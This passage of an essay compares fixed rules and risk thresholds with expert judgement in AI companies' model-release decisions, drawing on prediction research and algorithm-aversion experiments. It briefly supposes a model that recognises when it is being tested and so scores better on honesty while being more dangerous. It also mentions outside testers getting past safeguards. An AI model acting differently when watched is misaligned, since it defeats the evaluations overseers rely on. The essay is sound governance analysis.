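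A company or regulator could respond by increasing the expected loss from concealment. If outside audits added an average of 400 to the company's loss from a missed danger, the severe policy's point would fall from 50% to 50/500, or 10%. They could also let a test score trigger the safeguards automatically, instead of leaving the decision to the assessor. This removes one opportunity for wishful thinking, but staff still choose the test and decide how hard to push the model to show what it can do. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, worried that companies would make "half-spirited efforts" to show that capable models lacked dangerous abilities.

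### Deciding before or after

The main argument for setting a rule early is that people judge evidence more fairly before they know whose product it will stop. Gekker and colleagues, whose company Pattern Labs evaluates AI models, say that a threshold should be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They want any disagreement about the threshold to come up during test design, because it does much more damage during the final assessment. But they accept a description such as "high-school level" instead of a number if experts can recognise it.

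Painter, METR's policy director, gives two more reasons. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous may still agree on what a company should do if it does. Those who think the danger is far off should expect the commitment to place no burden on them. A commitment can also make leaders invest in safety earlier, since they can see that unfinished security work may delay a product. In his experience, such policies have led companies to hire people and devote resources to safety that they otherwise would not have.

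A weakness of fixed rules is that the people who write them can't foresee every case. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this trade-off in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, lawmakers decide what a *rule* requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a *standard* requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and make the law harder to predict. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that occur often and in similar forms.

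Suppose specialists at Heron's developer need 400 hours to write a good rule and 10 hours to apply it to each model, while a panel needs 50 hours per model. After ten models, both methods have taken 500 hours, and from then on the rule takes less time. But if the tests become saturated after three models, the rule will have taken 430 hours, compared with 150 for panels. A developer that releases frequent, similar updates has a stronger case for rules than one that is about to release the first model able to run its own experiments.

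This comparison is only about time. A panel might save the company hundreds of hours and still make worse decisions, because its members know which answer their employer wants. The case for a rule is therefore strongest when commercial pressure is greatest, even if the situation is new. A major release is likely to be both unusual and commercially valuable, so the arguments for judgement and for a rule are strongest at the same time.

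Companies have tried to make fixed rules more flexible with escape clauses. Painter thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a competitor had done so. Under the escape clause in METR's original proposal, a developer that crossed its red lines for this reason would have to notify the authorities and call for government action. Painter's main concern is that companies not pretend to have the risk under control when they don't. GovAI sees a danger in such clauses because a company that wants to use one has an incentive to argue that its model adds little to the existing risk. The clauses therefore bring back the kind of judgement that the rules were meant to limit.

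A company could reduce that danger by allowing anyone to propose an amendment but applying it only from the next model onwards. Heron's developers could then raise the limit from 60% to 65% if they had good reasons, but they couldn't use the change to release Heron. However, a mistaken rule might delay one harmless model.

### Trust, blame and liability

Experts may also care how a decision looks to others. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts adopt strict quantification mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. Numbers and set methods let strangers check a decision without having to trust the person who made it. Experts whose position is secure need this less and tend to defend their discretion.

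Porter's examples include the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed stricter methods of comparing costs and benefits as rival agencies and other powerful opponents challenged its projects. By contrast, leading British actuaries in the nineteenth century resisted attempts to reduce their work to fixed formulas and insisted that it required skilled judgement.

If Porter is right, safety specialists whose leaders trust them will see little reason to adopt fixed criteria until a government, the public or another part of the company stops trusting them. The evidence from AI companies is mixed. OpenAI proposed numerical limits for the industry after a year of damaging incidents, which fits Porter's thesis. But xAI dropped its published numbers after outsiders attacked them, and Anthropic reduced its reliance on preset tests while critics were questioning its commitments. Companies made these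 decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of what specialists want. The thesis also doesn't show whether trusted experts deserve their discretion, which depends partly on whether they predict better than a formula would.

Fear of blame gives people a more immediate reason to avoid numerical limits. If Heron's developer overrode its 60% limit, released the model at 62%, and someone then used it in an attack, a lawyer for the victims could use the March rule and the test report to show that the company had exceeded its own limit. The company might have had good reasons for the override, but it would have to explain them to a court and a hostile public. Without the rule, the lawyer would have to show that the specialists had judged the evidence badly, which is harder.

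Choosing the number also exposes a company to criticism, as xAI found with its honesty limit. A company that defines catastrophe by a number of deaths can expect headlines about how many deaths it considers acceptable. Kasirzadeh asks why such a definition should start at 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, and warns that companies might argue for a higher figure to escape stricter controls.

A written limit can also protect the employees who apply it from blame. An evaluator who followed the March rule can show that she did her job. If the rule was too lax, the blame shifts to the executive who signed it, who therefore has more to fear from the rule than she does. A specialist who voted to release Heron can point only to her own judgement. This lack of protection may be one reason some of the practitioners who helped design the fairness checklist wanted formal backing for their objections.

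The legal effects of a fixed limit are hard to predict. A court might find a company negligent even though it met its own limit, because the limit was too lax. It might also excuse a company for breaking a limit that was stricter than the law required. GovAI thinks Anthropic's old commitment to pause did mean that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to the company's reputation. But the exposure that makes a written commitment effective also gives companies a reason not to make one. If lawyers expect courts and journalists to treat any broken promise harshly, they will advise companies to promise less.

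One compromise is to put legal obligations and more ambitious goals in separate documents. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI notes this but doesn't say whether liability was the reason.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

Many of these arguments come together in the debate over risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer five arguments for them:

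- They concern harm to society itself, while a capability threshold may focus on an ability that turns out to be harmless.
- They allow a company to compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and to spend its safety budget consistently.
- They connect a risk estimate to a decision, so that leaders can't simply file it away.
- They make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.
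- They leave developers free to find better safeguards as the technology changes.

Koessler and two colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the main argument against quantified release criteria. AI has caused few disasters from which to calculate a rate, and experts have to guess at the number and skill of potential attackers. Another objection is that people can use a general-purpose technology in countless ways, and its developer can't foresee or take responsibility for all of them. The researchers reply that regulators can specify which harms count, as courts already do when they decide how far a person's liability extends.

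Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. Dividing the steps makes it harder for any one person to aim for a particular total, but it won't correct a bias the assessors share. If an attack has five steps and the assessor for each step understates its probability by 20%, the combined estimate will be 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it should be.

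The remaining objection is that someone has to make a moral decision about how much risk is acceptable, and existing regulations provide no obvious answer. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They answer that AI companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early.

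Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should "inform" decisions but not determine them. A company would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then work out which abilities would push risk above that limit without better safeguards. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds, which it would mainly rely on when deciding about releases. They would give risk thresholds a greater role if risk estimates became more reliable.

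This recommendation is a sensible response to poor risk estimates, but it gives up part of the benefit of a threshold, because a company that may weigh a risk limit against other considerations can still persuade itself that an excessive risk is acceptable. The recommendation also relies on capability tests being much less uncertain than risk estimates. That advantage has shrunk since 2024 as models have saturated many of the tests, although risk estimates have not necessarily improved.

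Koessler and colleagues also describe a compromise. Crossing a risk threshold could automatically require the company to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The company would commit to a response in advance without basing the release decision solely on an unreliable estimate. Notifying a board is also much less disruptive than a pause, so an assessor would have less reason to wait until she was nearly certain of the danger.

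## Studies comparing fixed rules with expert judgement

Most arguments for holistic judgement depend on the assumption that experts decide better than formulas. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1920s, mostly by having experts and formulas predict the same things about the same people. These studies measure how often experts are right, though none of them concerns AI releases. No AI developer has published such measurements.

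The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He considered questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if paroled, or whether an applicant would do well at law school. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to cases where the expert and the formula had the same information and chose from a short list of possible outcomes, and judged them by how often they were right. Meehl concluded that under those conditions the formula would never do worse than the expert.

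The earliest study he found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess looked for facts that predicted whether a prisoner would break parole. Burgess settled on 21, including the man's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. His formula gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

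In 1928 Burgess compared the formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the parole board.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Formula (ten points or more predicts success) | 86% | 51% |

The formula did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. It also gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

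### The broken leg

Meehl's most famous example illustrates the limits of formulas. Suppose records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of his going close to zero, while a formula that doesn't account for broken legs will still give 90%. Heron's specialists were in a similar position to someone who knows about the leg when they heard about the outside tester's trick.

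Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but replied that we can still count how often they are right when they think they have. An expert may also mistake a limp for a broken leg, and these errors could outnumber the real discoveries.

When an expert overrides a formula's yes-or-no predictions, the overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, even when the outcome the expert predicts is uncommon. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A formula that predicts success for everyone will be right 70 times. A parole officer who has met the men predicts that 20 of them will fail. If she picks the 20 at random, about 6 of them will fail, and so will about 24 of the other 80. She will then be right about 62 times (6 failures and 56 successes), which is worse than the formula. She beats the formula only if more than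 10 of her 20 fail, although only 30% of the men fail overall.

Recht argues that formulas beat expert judgement "almost by definition". If the future resembles the past and only average accuracy counts, the best prediction for a person is the most common outcome among past people with the same record. A formula fitted to past cases gives that prediction, so an expert can do better only by using information missing from the record. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the scoring method determines which procedure is best. His argument helps explain Meehl's result, but it also limits where that result applies, because the argument holds only when there are many comparable cases and an average is the right way to judge success.

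### How large the difference is

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies that compared formulas with expert judgement on questions about human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht, who counts 136 predictions in the meta-analysis, reports that experts did substantially better in just under 6% and that the rest were close. He also describes a later review of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured experts and the rest showed no clear difference.

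Experts were about as accurate as formulas in a large share of the studies, so a company that trusts its specialists is not necessarily making worse decisions. But if the company can't tell which method would be more accurate in its case, the formula is the safer choice, because formulas were rarely much less accurate than experts.

Hiring is closer to a release decision in that the experts usually know the organisation and have a file of varied evidence. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

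| What was predicted | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Career advancement | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Student grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group partly reflects chance features of that group, so it will do worse on the next. The last column corrects for this. After the correction, the formulas' advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes but remains large for job performance, which had the most samples. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that relying on holistic judgement in a moderately selective hiring process loses a quarter of the improvement in good hires that the tests and interviews could have produced.

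The clearest exception is a 1964 study in which university staff predicted the success of 38 graduate students better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54. The staff had also seen a measure of earlier achievement that the formula did not use, which may have helped them, but with so few students the result may also be luck. In a 1988 study of 141 employees, the assessors had everything in the formula plus the candidates' ability-test scores, but they predicted job performance less accurately than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.28.

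### Why crude formulas work

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 article by Dawes, reports that even formulas that haven't been fitted to any data can beat experts. This is more surprising than the success of formulas fitted to past outcomes, and Recht's argument explains only the latter.

Dawes's main example was his own department at the University of Oregon. He wanted to predict how its staff would later rate 111 graduate students, using each student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), earlier grades, and the selectivity of the student's first university. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although he could compare them for only 23 students. A fitted formula had a correlation of 0.38 when he tested it on students whose data had not been used to fit it. When he put the three measures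 on a common scale and added them with equal weights, the correlation was 0.48.

To see how this works, take two applicants whom Dawes describes. One has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between about 500 and 800 on the GRE, with grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so a simple method is to work out how far each applicant is along each range. (Dawes used standard deviations, which serve the same purpose.)

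- First applicant: (750 − 500)/300 + (3.3 − 3.0)/1 = 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13
- Second applicant: (680 − 500)/300 + (3.7 − 3.0)/1 = 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30

The second applicant scores higher. If the GRE counted double, the totals would be 1.97 and 1.90, and the first applicant would score higher. The choice of weights can therefore change the result in a close case, but it matters much less over many cases. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two unrelated measures on the same scale. One committee uses *X* + 2*Y* and another uses 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree about which measure is more important. Their scores will still have a correlation of (2 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

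Fitting the weights helps when there is enough data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each measure to predict new cases better than equal weights. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each, the fitted formula did better than equal weights, at 0.46 against 0.34. In a study of 90 students with 10 measures each, equal weights did slightly better, at 0.60 against 0.57.

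Experts predict less accurately than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Researchers can show this by replacing an expert with a formula built from the expert's own past judgements, without any information about which judgements were right. In the study of 90 students, the judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, but formulas built from the same judges' predictions reached 0.50. The formulas used no information that the judges lacked, but they gave each fact the same weight every time.

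Dawes thought people were good at deciding which facts matter and at recording them, but bad at combining them, so he did not conclude that organisations can do without experts. In one study, specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their recorded observations did predict survival. A hospital using the formula would still need specialists to make those observations.

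### Overrides in hiring and bail

Few organisations follow a formula automatically. Usually someone can override its recommendation, so the benefit depends on whether they do so in the right cases.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, published in 2018, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, the more often a manager went against the test, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave. If managers had gone against the test only when they knew something it had missed, the hires of those who did so often should have been at least as good as other managers'. Length of service is a narrow measure of a good employee,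 and some managers may have cared about something else. But staff turnover is expensive in such jobs, and reducing it was a main purpose of the test.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, also from 2018, examined a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail but did not require them to follow it. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. The results show that an organisation can adopt a formula, require people to look at it, and still make much the same decisions as before, though they don't show whether the judges were right to depart from the score. The same could happen with OpenAI's indicative thresholds, which do not bind its Safety Advisory Group.

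Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang directly examined the quality of judges' bail overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. This is hard because nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to allow for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The remaining 10% did better, and there was some evidence that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

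Some people, then, can recognise "broken legs", the exceptional cases in which a formula should be overruled. Dawes had noticed a similar minority in older studies. Five of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell two kinds of mental illness apart did better than an equal-weight formula, though none did better than the formula with fitted weights. Nine of the 43 bank loan officers who predicted which firms would go bankrupt did better than the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone.

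A court system could respond by giving more discretion to the judges whose overrides had worked, but an AI company would struggle to identify such people. Suppose one of Heron's specialists has disagreed with the company's rule on ten releases and was right on seven. Someone who guessed would do at least that well about 17% of the time. If all five specialists were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would have such a record is about 61%, so the company might promote her for being lucky. Like the courts, it would also be missing outcomes, because it can't observe what a model it holds back would have done in public.

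### Few releases and unknown outcomes

These fields have many similar cases and, apart from problems like the one in bail, known outcomes. AI companies have neither. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a formula with a fitted weight for each of Heron's three tests would need 45 to 60 earlier releases with known outcomes. A company that released a model every month would take about four or five years to collect them, and by then the tests would probably be saturated. Even then, the data would be useless for the worst risks. If none of the 60 models had helped anyone carry out a biological attack, a formula would have no basis for telling dangerous models from safe ones.

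This rules out a formula like Burgess's, but it doesn't make the specialists more reliable, because they also learn by finding out when they were wrong. An evaluator who has approved six models without a disaster will probably become more confident in her judgement, whether it is excellent or all six models happened to be harmless.

The lack of outcome data also affects only one source of the formulas' advantage, because consistency requires no data about disasters. A company could write down which test results count towards danger, put them on a common scale, and combine them the same way for every model. It could even derive the weights from its specialists' past decisions, as researchers did with the judges of student grades. It is unknown whether this would work as well for AI as for grades, but the inconsistency it is meant to correct seems just as likely in a release meeting as in an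 admissions committee.

Dawes describes a case where people used this approach without any data on outcomes. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries, and both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers could not agree on how important each quality was, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. A company could divide a release decision in the same way, with its leaders deciding how much weight each kind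 of harm deserves before its evaluators rate the model.

However, the Denver council had to choose the best of several bullets. Dawes defended equal weights partly by arguing that most important social decisions are comparisons of this kind, such as picking the best applicants for a fixed number of places. A company making a release decision must instead judge whether one model is safe enough. An equal-weight score might show that Heron is more dangerous than its predecessor without showing whether either should be on sale. Someone would still have to set the limit, and these studies offer little help with that.

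Kuncel and colleagues give three replies to the objection that a formula will fail when circumstances change, and two of them are weaker for AI than for hiring. The first is that what makes a good manager has hardly changed in decades, whereas an AI test may be out of date within a year. The second is that a formula will keep working unless one of its measures reverses direction, so that a high score becomes a bad sign. They say nobody has observed this in hiring, but it could plausibly happen in AI. A model that recognises when it is being tested may score better for honesty than a less capable model and be more dangerous. A formula that counted that score in the model's favour would then be wrong about the most dangerous models. The third reply, which also applies to AI, is that experts who realise circumstances have changed can revise the weights and apply the new formula consistently.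 Kuncel and colleagues expect this to work better than returning to case-by-case judgement.

### Measuring judgement before a disaster

Companies could get some of the missing feedback from less serious events. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that for rare and complex jobs, assessors should make specific predictions that someone can check later. Before Heron's release, each safety specialist could likewise write down the probability that outside testers will get past its safeguards within 30 days, or that users will report it for exceeding its instructions more often than they reported the previous model. The company could ask for dozens of such predictions with every release and compare them with those of a simple formula.

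A common way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a specialist gives a 20% chance that testers will get past the safeguards, a formula gives 60%, and the testers succeed, the specialist scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the formula scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. One result proves little, but a few hundred could show whether the specialists' judgement deserved more weight than the formula. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could not have been scored this way, because an answer of "<50%" doesn't give a single probability.

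Specialists who are good at predicting jailbreaks may not be good at predicting catastrophes. Their record on jailbreaks would still be better evidence of how well they predict catastrophes than their seniority or confidence. If a specialist predicted ordinary failures less accurately than a simple formula, there would be little reason to trust their predictions of rare ones.

To improve hiring judgements, Kuncel and colleagues also recommend starting from the formula's result, allowing only limited adjustments, recording the reason for each departure, and averaging the views of several assessors. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If each of Heron's five specialists typically misjudged the risk by 20 percentage points, and their errors were unrelated, the typical error of their average would be 20/√5, or about 9 points. They would need to write down their estimates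 before discussing them, so that the first speaker didn't influence the rest. But averaging would not reduce a bias that all five shared, such as a wish to meet the launch date.

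## Experiments on why people reject formulas, and what makes them accept them

Formulas often match or beat experts, yet people frequently choose the expert even when they could use a formula. To find out why, psychologists have offered people a formula, changed one thing about it or about what those people know, and recorded whether they use it.

### Seeing a formula make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a formula or on a person. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how each applicant later ranked among classmates. A formula built from hundreds of earlier students' records made predictions from the same details.

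One group watched the formula make 15 predictions and learned each student's true rank. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and learned how accurate they were. A third group saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the formula's would count for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentile points of the student's true rank.

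The formula's predictions missed by 22 points on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the formula would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the formula's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, even though their errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the formula's.

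Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the formula do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the formula was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its errors bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

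Participants judged the formula's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the admissions task, people who hadn't seen the formula perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. Before seeing any results, participants in the airline task expected the formula to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it actually got about 6. They also thought people were better than formulas at learning from mistakes and, in the admissions task, at spotting exceptions. Spotting exceptions is the ability that matters in Meehl's broken-leg example, and participants credited themselves with it without evidence that they had it.

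A company that reacted in this way would abandon good rules. Suppose Heron's developer has a rule that gives the wrong answer for one release in ten, while its panel is wrong for two in ten. The chance of at least one mistake from the rule in ten releases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the company dropped the rule after its first visible mistake, it would probably go back to the less accurate panel within ten releases.

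But in these experiments, the researchers knew that the formula was better. Nobody knows whether Heron's rule is better, so an evaluator who loses confidence in a test after finding leaked answers may be right to do so. The experiments are better evidence that people hold formulas and human judges to different standards. A safety team could check itself for this double standard by asking whether it would stop using the panel if the panel had made the same mistake.

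### Who prefers formulas

People don't necessarily start out disliking formulas. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. The researchers told half of them that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people.

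Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore have changed the guess to 174 in the first case and 177 in the second. Participants also preferred algorithmic advice when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, the researchers on average expected the opposite.

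These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because Logg and colleagues gave participants no information about the algorithm's past errors. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen the formula perform tended to prefer it or be indifferent. Participants lost confidence in the formula after seeing it make mistakes.

The preference for formulas was also weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past results. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the formula, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own judgement. Some apparent distrust of formulas may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

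Experts were even less receptive to advice from algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 301 online participants and 70 people who worked in American national security to estimate a man's weight and to forecast electric car sales, sanctions over cyberattacks, and Brexit. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals largely ignored both. As a result, when the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. The accuracy finding rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

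A safety specialist at an AI company meets all three conditions that make people less willing to use a formula. She has seen the tests fail, the rule would replace her own judgement, and she is an expert. Logg's online participants are therefore a poor guide to how she would react. The national security professionals are a better guide, but they were competing for an iPad and their answers could not hurt anyone. Most of the other participants in both sets of experiments were students or online workers who could win a few dollars. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might use a formula more carefully than these participants did, or might be more afraid to rely on it.

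Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues offer a broader explanation of the conflicting results in a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*. They found that people tend to prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable and don't think the decision requires attention to the individual case. On this account, specialists who regard every new model as unlike the last would resist a formula even if they thought it was accurate.

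### Credit, blame and autonomy

Someone may also avoid a formula because of what other people will think. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) gave people a written account of a visit to a doctor and asked them to rate the doctor. In some versions, the doctor used a computer program to help with the diagnosis. The researchers ran the experiment with students, 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room, and 131 medical students. Every group gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no program.

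The medical students' ratings are the most relevant to how a profession sees itself. The students read about a doctor who followed the computer program's advice, treated the patient less aggressively than it recommended, treated the patient more aggressively, or had no program. They rated the doctor without a program highest, above even those who overrode the program.

A follow-up by Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, examined whether patients objected to the computer or to any outside help. According to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), patients rated doctors who decided alone or consulted colleagues more highly on several qualities than doctors who used a computer aid. If the public judged AI companies the same way, a company that said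 "our experts discussed it" would look more competent than one that said "we applied our formula", whichever method was more accurate.

But when doctors used the aid, patients were also less likely to blame them for a bad outcome. So a doctor who wants credit for good diagnoses has a reason to avoid the aid, while one who is worried about complaints has a reason to use it. Similarly, Heron's specialists may get less credit for a good release decision if they used a formula, and less blame for a disaster.

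These ratings may exaggerate the damage to a doctor's reputation. Shaffer told American Medical News (2013) that participants who read a scenario can't see the doctor's white coat or the degrees on the wall, so they may be more suspicious of a computer than they would be in a real consultation.

Hiring managers also worry about credit. Two studies in *Threat of Technological Unemployment* (Nolan, Carter and Dalal, 2016) found that managers received less credit for a hiring decision if they had used a structured interview or combined the results by formula. Managers expected this and were less willing to use these methods because they feared that their employers would value them less.

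*Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews* (Nolan, Dalal and Carter, 2020) measured the effect in 360 American workers with hiring experience. Each participant imagined hiring an assistant and compared two kinds of interview. In the structured one, they would ask every candidate the same questions, score the answers on set scales, add up the scores, and hire whoever had the highest total. In the other, they would choose different questions for each candidate and rely on their expert judgement. Participants answered on five-point scales.

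| | Structured interview | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Others would see the decision as my doing | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Using this method would make me seem less valuable | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| I would use this method | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Participants were far more certain that they would lose credit than that they would seem less valuable. Even for the structured interview, their average answer on whether they would seem less valuable was below the neutral value of 3. Their willingness to use the two methods differed only slightly.

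A statistical analysis suggested that the concern about credit explained why participants preferred judgement. When Nolan and colleagues held beliefs about credit and professional value constant, participants slightly preferred the structured interview. However, participants had answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who simply disliked the structured interview might have rated it badly on everything, which would produce a similar pattern.

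People may also reject formulas because they want autonomy. *Need for Autonomy and Resistance to Standardized Employee Selection Practices* (Nolan and Highhouse, 2014) reported two experiments with an imaginary hiring decision. People expected less autonomy from structured interviews and formulas, and the autonomy a procedure allowed affected whether they intended to use it. But in *Basic Psychological Need Fulfillment and User Resistance to Objective and Analytical Decision-Making*, a doctoral dissertation that Highhouse supervised, two experiments with 555 working adults found that redesigning the procedures to meet psychological needs such as autonomy and competence did not significantly change people's intentions. People who saw more scope for autonomy in a method were more willing to use it, but that correlation doesn't show that giving them more autonomy would make them more willing.

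### Telling people that a formula works

Evidence of a formula's accuracy may persuade people who reject it because they underestimate it, but the form of that evidence seems to matter. In the 2015 experiments, participants received feedback after every prediction. Most saw the formula outperform them, but the feedback made them less likely to use it.

People may accept an AI more readily if they see a summary of its performance than if they watch it make each mistake. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from research that had concluded that people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. They found this was true only when both had performed equally well in the past. When participants knew the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred it. Seeing only the overall result may have made them more accepting,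 but they were also choosing between two outside providers, so their own judgement was not under threat.

This is relevant to a company that compares its specialists' predictions with those of a simple formula. If the company announces each result as it comes in, the specialists may remember the formula's most obvious failures. The company could instead collect a few hundred predictions and then report the average scores for the specialists and the formula together. No experiment described here has directly compared these two ways of reporting.

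Nolan and colleagues' 2020 experiment also tested whether information could persuade people to use structured interviews. Some participants read that structured interviews explained 32% of the variation in job performance, while unstructured ones explained 4%. Without this information, 36% of participants preferred the structured interview. The share was 60% among those who read how much predictive power they would lose by using the unstructured interview, and 49% among those who read how much they would gain by using the structured one. The difference between 49% and 36% was not statistically significant.

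The increase from 36% to 60% is large, but each group had only about 50 people, and this was the biggest of 21 differences the researchers tested. Among participants who read warnings about both lost predictive power and lawsuits, only 44% preferred the structured interview. A second good reason is unlikely to cancel out the first, so chance may account for part of the result. The main analysis of how willing people were to use each method found no significant effect from the information.

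Participants who learned how poorly unstructured interviews predicted performance worried more that using one would make them look less valuable (an average of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those who received no information). Their concern about the structured interview hardly changed, although the researchers had expected it to rise. The experiment measured only preferences and intentions, so it can't show whether anyone would have hired better people. If safety specialists have similar worries, published evidence about the accuracy of expert release decisions could weaken their reputational reason for preferring judgement, but no such evidence exists yet.

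### Letting people adjust a formula

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a different remedy, which was to let people change the formula's answers. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked in a mathematics test. They learned that a formula was available and that it missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. The researchers assigned them to one of four sets of terms:

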